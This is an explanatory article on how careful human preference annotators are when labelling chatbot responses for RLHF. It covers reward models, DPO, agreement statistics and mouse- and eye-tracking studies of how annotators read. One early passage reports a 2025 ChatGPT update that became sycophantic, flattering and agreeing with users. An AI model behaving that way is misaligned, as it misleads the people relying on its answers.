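# How reliable are the human preference labels used to train chatbots? Annotator attention and effort

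## How people's comparisons are used to train a chatbot

A preference label records which of two chatbot responses a person judged better. This person is called an annotator and is usually paid. Both responses answer the same prompt, which is either a single message or the whole conversation up to that point. Companies collect tens of thousands of these labels or more to train their chatbots, because most people can recognise a good answer but nobody has written a formula for one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce the responses that people's judgements favour.

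An annotator can spend ten minutes or ten seconds on a comparison, and the label looks the same. How far to trust the label depends on how carefully the annotator read the responses and on how training handles labels made with little reading.

### One comparison

Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets?" Response A is short and a little dry, and it warns that ibuprofen can interfere with several common blood-pressure drugs. Response B is longer and friendlier, and it says the combination is safe. The annotator clicks on A, which adds one row to the dataset. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write such a row as a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label Z that is either 1 or 0.

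Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write them: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The label records only which answer the annotator found better, and both may be wrong.

Many interfaces also ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale without ties. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, uses a scale from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Developers often discard this extra information. Lambert notes that training reduced the eight-point scale to a binary choice, so "slightly better" and "much better" counted the same.

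Some of the early datasets came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for modest pay. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and developers buy it through data companies such as Scale AI. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and provide weekly batches for six weeks, with developers discarding a good part of the early batches. Developers have to reserve comparisons in mathematics or programming, which require specialist knowledge, weeks ahead.

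Ordinary users also judge chatbot answers. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025, mentions tests in which a small number of users choose between side-by-side answers. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes, may have helped make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

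Paid annotators follow instructions agreed on by the buyer and the data company, often long documents with many corner cases and priorities. The main criteria are broad, such as "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". HelpSteer2, the smaller predecessor of HelpSteer3, divides quality into helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Users who click thumbs up or down in a chat window have no such instructions and can reward a response for any reason.

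### From the label to the model

The classic route from labels to a chatbot runs through a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, a score for how good the response is. Developers fit it to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

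P(annotator chooses A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that an annotator chooses A over B depends only on the difference r_A − r_B, called the reward gap here. At a gap of 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one. At a gap of 1.1, the odds are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1, so the annotator chooses A about 75% of the time. At a gap of 2.2, this rises to about 90%.

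During training the reward model pays a penalty for each label equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that label, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Take a pair where the model's current gap is 1.1. A label for A costs it 0.29 and pushes the gap up slightly. A label for B costs 1.39 and pulls the gap down three times as hard. The two forces balance when A gets three labels for every one that B gets, so the gap settles at whatever value matches the split among annotators. (Datasets often have just one label per pair. In that case the model has to estimate the split by pooling pairs that resemble each other.)

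The fitting procedure therefore treats the split in the labels the same way, whatever caused it. If the model already scores a pair as clear-cut, a mistaken label on that pair also affects the fit more than a correct one would.

Once the reward model is ready, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator needs to look at these new responses, so a scoring error that comes from the comparisons can affect many responses beyond those the annotators compared.

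Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write its penalty as −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and

Δ = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the chatbot being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this stage. So Δ measures how far training has moved the chatbot towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. The constant β controls how freely the chatbot can drift from the frozen copy. The product βΔ plays the same role as the reward gap in a reward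 model, so DPO also treats the labels as accurate.

### What part human comparisons play now

This method took shape between 2020 and 2022. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using people's comparisons of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, used comparisons to train a reward model, then reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, a general-purpose model that came shortly before ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had annotators talk with a model and choose between two replies during the conversation, judging them for helpfulness or harmlessness.

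Human comparisons are no longer central to the last phase of training. Much of that phase now uses rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests, or on a rubric (a written list of criteria). *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats this kind of reinforcement learning as a standard stage. Many of the people still involved in training now build tasks. The five datasets in that study, for example, came from experts working through the data company Surge AI.

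Training on human comparisons is still a separate stage. NVIDIA trained its model Nemotron 3 Super first on checkable rewards, which it called the primary stage, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the RLHF stage was meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction, which no test suite captures well. For the successor model, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher" for chat, primarily with RLHF, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists newly collected preference data as part of that training.

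NVIDIA's recent reward models are generative, meaning that they are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers in which generative reward models generalise better than plain Bradley-Terry models. Their training still rewards them for matching the preference rankings and helpfulness scores in a labelled dataset. The dataset combines HelpSteer3, some synthetic safety data, and votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same blend. One set of human judgements, including any careless ones, can therefore shape several successive models.

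The other alternative to human comparisons is AI feedback, where a language model does the comparing, which is much cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, while a fully synthetic one, with both the conversation and the label generated by models, costs one to two cents. They then trained three base models on human and synthetic data, spending the same amount on each. At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset they tried. With 10,000 human-labelled examples, which cost $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched synthetic data on summarisation.

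This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an AI judge decided which trained model had won, and it may well share some preferences with the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data. The judge that picked the winners agreed with each of two of the paper's authors about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

Some schemes combine human and AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models then use it as a guide to produce a much larger "silver" set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large AI-labelled set with a smaller human-labelled one to correct for possible systematic differences between AI and human labels. If anything, careless human labelling matters more in these schemes, because each human label influences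 many AI labels.

The public doesn't know how much human comparison data goes into the leading commercial chatbots. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and much of the detailed evidence above comes from a single company that publishes its training methods. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that human preference data may become less important, but argue that it is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. That seems about right for now. Human comparisons are one of several sources of training feedback, and they matter most where answers can't be checked automatically.

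### Reliability and validity

A label can be bad in two ways. It may be unreliable, so that asking again would produce a different answer, or invalid, meaning it measures something other than the quality the developer had in mind.

An annotator can be perfectly reliable, in the sense of consistent, and still be wrong. One who always picks the longer response would choose B in the ibuprofen example every time, and B is the wrong choice. AI judges raise the same problem. The one that labelled data for Banerjee and colleagues voted 32 times on every pair, and on helpfulness about 92% of the votes matched the majority for their pair. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't mean the judge's verdicts reflect what people prefer.

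Annotators may also interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal that they were judging different things.

The same authors give an example of unreliability from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a scale that goes up to 100. One annotator saw a routine friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

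Random errors weaken the training signal but tend to cancel out over many labels, whereas a bias that annotators share gets stronger as a developer buys more labels. Researchers have nevertheless found reliability much easier to study, because they can measure it from two labels for the same comparison, without knowing the right answer.

### Measuring agreement

Here are ten comparisons with labels from two annotators (the data are invented):

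| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | A | B | A |

They agree on eight out of ten. That sounds respectable until one remembers that two people flipping coins would agree on about five. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that takes its name from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

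α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20 (12 As and 8 Bs) differ, which is 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or 0.505. So alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

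Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If each annotator had chosen B only once, on different comparisons, they would still agree on eight out of ten, but alpha would be about −0.06, slightly worse than chance. When A and B are about equally common, as they will be if software shuffles the order of the responses, alpha is close to twice the raw agreement, minus one. By that rule of thumb, the 63% agreement that Banerjee and colleagues quote for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.26.

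Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels, and graded scales, where it can treat ratings of 3 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 3 and −3. It can't identify the cause of a disagreement.

### Why the same comparison can get different labels

Imagine that 75% of annotators choose A, the dry but accurate answer about ibuprofen. At least four quite different situations would produce that number.

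Perhaps half of the annotators read both responses properly and all chose A, while the other half clicked at random to finish sooner. About half of the random clicks would land on A, so 75% of all annotators would choose it. Liu and colleagues expect a lot of this carelessness when nobody monitors the work, because annotators get tired and want to save effort.

Alternatively, all the annotators may have been conscientious, but the difference was hard to see. In that case, half knew about the drug interaction and chose A, while the others read every word, noticed nothing wrong with either response, and guessed. Better tools might help those who guessed more than better motivation would. The protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* lets annotators use search engines and AI assistants while they label.

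The same split can arise when two responses are almost equally good. If response B also contained the warning, the two would differ only slightly in wording, and each annotator might lean towards A but pick B one time in four. Lambert reproduces two real ChatGPT answers so similar in content that choosing between them is mostly noise. Sometimes there is nothing to prefer at all, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the greeting with three scores. In other cases, an annotator has reasons both for and against an answer. One PRISM annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next.

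Finally, annotators may want different things. If both answers are accurate, three quarters of annotators might prefer the shorter one and a quarter the warmer one, and each would make the same choice next week. None of them has made an error, and the label varies only because different annotators might get the task.

A reward model fitted to any of these splits would produce the same gap of 1.1. This is right for the close call. It is much too small where half the annotators were careless or missed the error, because informed readers would choose A nearly every time. Where tastes differ, a single gap doesn't describe anyone's preferences.

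Showing people the same comparison again would help to identify differences of taste, since annotators who disagree for that reason would give the same answer again. Carelessness is harder to separate from the other causes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain most of the inconsistency they found, because it persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks. But passing a check doesn't show that someone was still attentive an hour later on a dull item. In one of their examples, an annotator rated a reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and they suspect that the 47 came from not reading carefully.

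The causes also overlap, because an annotator who reads less will find more differences hard to see. An annotator can tell at a glance that response B is friendly, but will notice its error only after reading both the question and the answer and thinking about whether the answer fits the question.

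## What annotators read before choosing: a mouse-tracking study

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the question and the answers annotators read. Its labelling page blurs all the text except for a small window around the cursor, so an annotator has to move the mouse along the lines to read them. The page logs every movement, so each label in the resulting dataset, PreferRead, comes with a record of which words the annotator uncovered, in what order and for how long.

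### The comparisons and the annotators

PreferRead reuses 1,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues (2022) collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sample is random, but it excludes the longest tenth of comparisons, to spare annotators very long texts, and pairs in which both responses had fewer than three words, such as "Sounds good" and "No problem". The average comparison had an 84-word prompt and about 270 words of responses.

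The researchers hired 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person did a tutorial and ten comparisons for $3, making 3,000 trials in all. Three people judged each comparison. The instructions asked annotators to read the dialogue and both responses carefully, to read as normally as possible, and to re-read anything they wanted. The software randomised the side on which each response appeared. After choosing, annotators ticked a reason, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise".

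The researchers dropped trials in which an annotator had read less than 10% of the words, 1.9% of the total. Some of these were probably slips, because annotators couldn't go back after an accidental click. The low number is mildly reassuring, but these annotators knew they were reading with the cursor and had only ten comparisons to make. Someone several hours into a shift might read less.

### From cursor movements to reading times

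Psycholinguists call the method mouse tracking for reading, or MoTR. Wilcox and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to collect data similar to eye tracking cheaply over the web, according to *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* (Oğuz, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Webcam eye tracking is an alternative, but in two studies cited in *MouseView.js* (Anwyl-Irvine, Armstrong and Dalmaijer, 2021), more than 60% of participants failed the calibration. MoTR needs to blur the text because on an ordinary page the cursor follows the eyes only weakly when responses are short, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*.

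The researchers calculate reading times from the log by first adding up the time the cursor spends on a word's characters during each visit. They discard visits shorter than 160 milliseconds (ms), when the cursor is probably passing through, and visits longer than 4,000 ms, when the annotator has probably stopped reading. They then sum the remaining visits to each word. If the cursor spends 270 ms on "ibuprofen", crosses "with" in 70 ms, and returns to "ibuprofen" for 200 ms, "ibuprofen" gets a reading time of 470 ms and "with" gets none. Word coverage is the share of words with at least one visit of 160 ms or more.

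These cut-offs affect how to interpret the results. A cursor that spends 160 ms on each word covers 375 words a minute. An annotator who moves the window faster than that may still take in a good deal, but most of the words will count as unread. If an annotator stops for five seconds to think about a suspicious claim, the cleaning step deletes that time.

### How well the cursor stands in for the eye

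The original validation found that MoTR reading times correlate well with eye-tracking data. Oğuz and colleagues had 64 people read Russian sentences with a mouse, then compared their behaviour with eye-tracking data from an earlier study that used similar sentences. Some sentences contained an adjective or verb whose gender didn't match its noun. The table shows how this error affected the way people read the noun.

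| Effect of the error | Eye tracking | MoTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time on the first reading of the noun | 13 ms | 32 ms |
| Extra total time on the noun | 66 ms | 80 ms |
| Increase in the chance of looking back from the noun | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Both methods detected the error. Their estimates of the extra time are rough, and the margins of error overlap a lot. The methods differ more clearly in how much readers looked back, which matters for PreferRead because it relies heavily on re-reading. Moving the mouse back takes more effort than looking back, so annotators on a normal page probably re-read more than PreferRead suggests. This is only an inference, since the Russian study measured glances back within a sentence, while PreferRead counts returns to a whole response or prompt.

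MoTR also works on longer texts. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) used it on news articles, shown one paragraph at a time. The thesis *Blind Mice* (Carlin-Coleman, 2025) used it to reproduce an eye-tracking result on long, complex sentences. Trackpad users in that study took longer to read than mouse users but otherwise read the same way.

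None of these three studies asked people to choose between two texts. Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues came closer by letting people uncover two pictures side by side, but pictures don't need reading. There is therefore good evidence that MoTR measures how long people spend on a word, but weaker evidence that it measures how they divide their effort between a prompt and two responses.

### How much annotators read

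Here are the main results for each part of a comparison:

| | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 84 | 142 | 130 |
| Word coverage | 0.59 | 0.55 (both responses) | 0.55 (both responses) |
| Average words skipped | – | 15.6 | 21.7 |
| Trials in which annotators re-read it | 26.1% | 38.4% | 25.4% |

Even careful readers don't stop on every word, so a coverage of 0.55 doesn't mean that annotators ignored almost half of each response. According to *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2*, eye-tracking research shows that people skip about one in three words on a first reading, mostly short, common or predictable ones. If the cursor skipped words at the same rate as the eye, a thorough reader's coverage would be about 0.67. On that basis, annotators read roughly four fifths of the responses and a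 little more of the prompts. This estimate is crude because the window also reveals the words next to the cursor, and because coverage includes anything the annotator read on a second visit.

Annotators covered slightly more of the prompt than of the responses. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it may have little to do with how important they thought the prompt was, since prompts are shorter and people normally read them first. The average also doesn't show selective reading within a prompt, which may contain several turns of conversation. In one example, about how many egg yolks to eat in a day, the annotator spent more time on the user's questions than on the chatbot's long-winded earlier reply. This seems sensible, since the new response has to answer those questions.

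The skipping was uneven. Annotators rarely skipped words near the start of a response, but skipped more and more of them towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. (The paper doesn't define a skipped word exactly. It must be narrower than a word without coverage, since a coverage of 0.55 leaves about 60 words uncovered in an average response, far more than 16 or 22.)

De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise a poor response early and don't finish reading it. That is plausible and often harmless, because the rest of a response hardly matters if it begins with a misunderstanding of the question. But the figures would look the same if some annotators stopped reading a response because it was dull, then rejected it without having seen its best part. Annotators also went back to their chosen response more often, and each time they could uncover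 words they had missed. Some of the difference in skipping could therefore have arisen after they had more or less decided.

Skipping the end of a response matters most when the error is there. Suppose the friendly answer about ibuprofen gives three paragraphs of good general advice and only then says, wrongly, that the combination is safe. An annotator who stops after two paragraphs has read most of the answer but missed the one sentence that should decide the comparison. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses to encourage annotators to finish reading.

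Time spent on a passage is also weak evidence of whether the annotator liked it. When one user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties, one response digressed to claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered over this claim, then chose that response over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

### Going back to the responses and the prompt

The researchers counted a part as re-read if the annotator left it for another part and then came back. A visit had to last at least a second, which filters out accidental mouse crossings. By this measure, annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. Few annotators did so in all ten of their trials or in none, so re-reading wasn't simply a fixed habit of some of them.

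De Langis and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators "rarely revisit the prompt", and they kept the phrase in the version published at a conference in May 2026 (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Their own figures don't support it. Annotators went back to the prompt in 26.1% of trials, slightly more often than to the rejected response, and in nearly half of the trials with any re-reading. The 26.1% must be a share of all trials, because the rates for the prompt and the two responses add up to 89.9%, and they would add up to at least 100% if they covered only trials with re-reading.

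The true figure may be higher still, because a prompt can be as short as four words, and an annotator can check one that short in less than a second, which wouldn't count. Many annotators may also remember a short prompt well enough not to need it again. A better summary is that annotators returned to the prompt about as often as to the response they rejected, and less often than to the one they chose.

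Among annotators who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, whereas an even split between the two responses would give at most 50%. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting, but whichever response an annotator looks at last may also have a slight advantage. On any page where people click on or near their choice, the cursor also has to end up there, although the one-second rule should remove most of these movements.

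The study also measured path length, the number of moves between parts. Reading the prompt, then one response, then the other takes two moves. The average was 2.47, which is oddly low because the re-reading rates imply about 0.9 returns per trial. If annotators had visited all three parts every time, the average would be at least 2.9. Either they skipped a part in many trials, or the researchers counted visits differently for the two measures.

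The researchers found no relation between re-reading and how similar the two responses were in meaning, as judged by a language model. Annotators might still re-read more when two responses are close in quality, which similarity in meaning doesn't reliably measure. For example, one answer saying that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets and another saying that it isn't could be rated very similar because they share a topic and most of their words, even though they are far apart in quality.

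### How often the annotators agreed

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means pairs of annotators agreed roughly 62.5% of the time if A and B are about equally common. Each comparison had three annotators, so either all three chose the same response or one was outvoted. If all three agree on a share u of comparisons, the average agreement between pairs is u + (1 − u)/3. Setting this to 0.625 shows that all three agreed on about 44% of comparisons, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

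The researchers also report that their annotators "align" 59% of the time, which they compare with the 63% agreement in Anthropic's original study. If the 59% describes agreement among the new annotators, it is too low to fit an alpha of 0.25, so it is more likely to be their agreement with the original labels. Either way, agreement was low despite conditions that seem to favor careful work (an approval rating of at least 95%, a tutorial and a short session).

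### Reading behaviour and agreement

The researchers then compared pairs of annotators who agreed on a comparison with pairs who disagreed:

| Measure | Pairs who agreed | Pairs who disagreed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path length | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.683 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

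The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if agreement were unrelated to the measure. The researchers corrected for running several tests, which with four tests means requiring a p-value below 0.0125. Path length and reading time meet that threshold, but overlap in the words both annotators focused on does not.

These differences are small. Pairs of annotators who disagreed read about 7% more slowly, or around six extra seconds on an average pair of responses. Individual reading speeds vary much more. Popescu and Nisioi (2025), in *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, used MoTR with five readers, whose average times ranged from 436 to 604 ms per word. One annotator's speed on a single comparison is therefore a poor predictor of whether another annotator would agree.

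De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag abnormally fast reading as a sign of poor quality, but in their data the faster readers agreed slightly more. Extremely fast annotators may well still be careless, which an average over mostly cooperative people wouldn't reveal.

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed (p = 0.001). Looping, or going back and forth between the two responses, was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). About 18% of trials contained a loop.

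The definition of a loop partly explains how re-reading can go with higher agreement and looping with lower agreement, even though anyone who loops is also re-reading. The paper defines a loop in one place as going back and forth at least once and in another as at least twice. "At least twice" fits the other results better, because a single trip back from B to A already means re-reading A, and annotators re-read their chosen response more than twice as often as they looped. On this definition, about two thirds of the trials with re-reading contained no loop, and these trials can raise the average agreement for re-reading even if looping goes with low agreement.

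The paper gives the test statistics for these results but not the agreement rates. If each test used about 3,000 observations, the statistics imply that agreement was around six percentage points higher with re-reading than without it, and around seven points lower with looping than without it. The agreement rates in this table are invented, but they come close to both results:

| What the annotator did | Share of trials | Agreement with another annotator (invented) |
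| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-read nothing | 46% | 59% |
| Re-read without looping | 36% | 70% |
| Looped | 18% | 57% |

Annotators who re-read agreed 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who didn't. Those who looped agreed 57% of the time, compared with 64% for everyone else.

An annotator who leans towards A and looks at it again is probably checking a decision, while one who keeps switching between A and B is probably still undecided. The cursor trace doesn't show why they are undecided.

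### What might explain these links

Difficulty is the most obvious explanation. People read slowly, go back and forth, and disagree when a comparison is hard. With an easy one, they can glance back at the better answer to confirm it and move on, and most people will choose the same answer. De Langis and colleagues interpret the link between re-reading and agreement as a sign that deliberate review goes with better annotation. They may be right, but the data would look much the same if re-reading didn't improve accuracy. Telling annotators to re-read more, or to read faster, might therefore not change their labels.

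The dataset allows a better test than the one the researchers ran, which is to compare the reading behavior of annotators who disagreed about the same text. When two annotators outvoted a third, the difficulty of the comparison can't explain differences between them, because all three were given the same text. If the outvoted annotator had usually skipped more or re-read less, effort would be a more likely cause. The researchers have released their code and data, so someone could run this test.

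A second problem is that annotators can agree and still be wrong. The researchers conclude from the coverage result that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality. But annotators tended to skip the ends of responses, so two of them could miss the same late error. Testing whether skimming does harm would require comparisons with a known right answer, preferably including some in which the decisive error comes near the end.

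The researchers used ordinary chi-square tests and independent t-tests, which treat every observation as separate, and they mention no adjustment for repeated measurements. But each person contributed ten trials, and each trial counts towards two pairs, one with each of the other annotators. A slow reader with unusual tastes would therefore appear as up to twenty slow, disagreeing pairs. If that happened often, the true uncertainty would be larger than the tests suggest. The reading-time result has a t-statistic of 2.73, and a 10% increase in the standard error would push it below the corrected threshold of about 2.5. The path-length result, at 3.3, is further above the threshold. Ding and colleagues, using the same kind of mouse data, fitted models that give each reader and each word a separate baseline, and a similar analysis would suit PreferRead.

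Blurring also makes the task less natural. On a normal page, people can look over a whole response, notice a list or a refusal, and decide where to read closely. With a small window, they have to move the mouse around to find these things. This could make them read more evenly, or give up sooner because reading this way is tiresome. In the pilot study, 20 of the 68 people who left comments mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window helped them focus, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down.

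The skipped endings are still the finding most worth following up, partly because the sample left out the longest tenth of the comparisons, where annotators have the most to gain by stopping early. The responses it included came from 2022 chatbots and were fairly short, with none longer than 338 words.

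## Eye and cursor recordings of people judging chatbot answers

PreferRead's blurred page shows which words an annotator uncovered, but it also changes how people read. Two other datasets record people judging chatbot answers with all the text visible. OASST-ETC used an eye tracker in a laboratory, and IFLLM used online workers' own webcams and mice.

### OASST-ETC: reading in a laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged pairs of responses. All the participants had at least a master's degree. The prompts and responses came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each of 360 prompts, the researchers picked the two responses that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart. Each participant judged 30 pairs and could skip up to 15 prompts that they didn't know enough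 about.

Participants saw the prompt on its own screen, rated each response in turn, and then chose between them. They never saw both responses at once, so the recordings can't show the back-and-forth comparison that PreferRead captured.

The responses were short, averaging 58 words. Participants looked at about half of the words and spent roughly half a second in total on each of those. That is about 15 seconds per response, or about 230 words a minute, which is an ordinary reading speed. But readers usually skip only one word in three, not half. Some of the apparent skipping may be measurement error, because the tracker took only 60 readings a second and the researchers had to assign each fixation (a pause of the eye) to the nearest word.

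Participants spent slightly more time per word on the non-preferred responses. The table gives the size of the difference in standard deviations. The last column comes from a model that predicts eye movements from a response's text alone.

| Extra attention per word to the non-preferred response | All pairs | Pairs that all three readers judged | Predicted from the text, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
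| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Length of the first fixation | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06 (not significant) |

(The paper calls the pairs in the middle column "unanimous", but this seems to mean that all three people assigned to a pair judged it, not that they agreed. If each person had picked 30 of the 45 prompts at random, all three would have judged about 107 pairs, which is the number reported.)

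A difference of 0.20 is small. If the differences follow a bell curve, people spent more time per word on the non-preferred response in about 58% of pairs.

Another problem is that "preferred" here refers to the OASST1 volunteers' ranking, which the participants' own choices matched only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If reading time depended only on which response the participant was going to choose, the 42% of mismatched pairs would cancel most of the effect, leaving 16% of it. The true difference would then have to be about six times as large as the one in the table, or more than a full standard deviation, which is hard to believe.

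It is more likely that the texts themselves differed. The preferred responses were much longer, and people may read short texts more thoroughly. The non-preferred ones may also have been clumsier, which slows reading. The predicted eye movements support this kind of explanation, since the model had no access to anyone's choice and still produced longer first fixations on the non-preferred responses. (On the smaller set of pairs, none of the predicted differences was significant.)

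### IFLLM: reading on people's own computers

Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers picked topics they wanted to know more about from a list of Wikipedia titles, then asked chatbots at least three questions about each. The data cover 695 side-by-side comparisons and 641 judgements of a single answer. The page logged the position of the worker's gaze and cursor in the text about ten times a second.

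The sample is smaller than these totals suggest, because 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. Of the 83 people who took part, 39 fell below at least one threshold for how much of their gaze was on the responses or how much of the text they viewed. The researchers also checked workers' written summaries of their conversations. They removed 24 people, who had done only 9.4% of the tasks, leaving 59.

A badly calibrated webcam could put a careful reader below the thresholds, so we can't conclude that nearly half of the workers weren't paying attention. But because of the filter, the remaining data probably understate how often people skim.

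IFLLM workers looked mostly at the early part of a response. They quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but lingered near the beginning of long ones and moved on slowly. This fits the skipped endings in PreferRead, although IFLLM workers also had to scroll to reach the end of a long response.

Workers also got through the left response faster than the right one. In the right-hand box they looked most at the opening words, while in the left-hand box they looked most at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. The software assigned chatbots to the boxes at random, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain these patterns. The opening words on the right and the end of the first line on the left are both close to the middle of the screen, which may explain why gaze concentrated there. People may actually look there more as they move between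 the boxes, or the webcam software may place their gaze too near the centre.

Individuals varied a lot around these averages. When Chang and colleagues grouped similar gaze paths, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response at all. Others read it and then paused to record their judgement or type the next question. The researchers rescaled every session to the same length, so the groups reflect the shape of a path but not its duration. Ten seconds of steady reading would look the same as two minutes of it.

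### Predicting the choice from the recording

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a worker had chosen. They turned each recording into numerical features, including how far into each response the worker got, how long their gaze and cursor stayed in each box, and their average position in each of 20 slices of time. They also used the lengths of the question and the responses.

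Next, they trained a random forest, which uses the most common prediction from many decision trees. They kept the 50 features that contributed most to its predictions and trained a new forest on those. To test it, they divided the 695 comparisons into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
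| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the text with no extra training | 53.0% |
| ModernBERT (a small language model) trained on the text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT trained on the text and the recordings | 59.0% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, best 50 features | 64.2% |
| The same without cursor features | 60.9% |
| The same without gaze features | 62.7% |

The paper's headline rise in accuracy, from 55% to 64%, overstates the improvement. The researchers chose the best 50 features using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing, which favours features that matched the test choices by luck. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, or about 36 more correct predictions than the text-only ModernBERT made. That comparison changes the type of model as well as adding the recordings. Adding the recordings to ModernBERT raised its accuracy by 3.5 percentage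 points.

The forest may also have learned the habits of particular workers, since the paper doesn't mention keeping each person's comparisons together when splitting the data. But adding an input that identified which of the five most active workers had made a choice didn't improve its predictions, so this may not matter much.

Even so, the recordings seem to contain information that the text lacks. The further a worker read into a response, the more likely they were to choose it, although this levelled off for people who had read very little or a lot. The cursor was more useful than the gaze, particularly for long responses, where people have to put the mouse over the text to scroll. But the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, so an ordinary user's cursor would probably reveal less.

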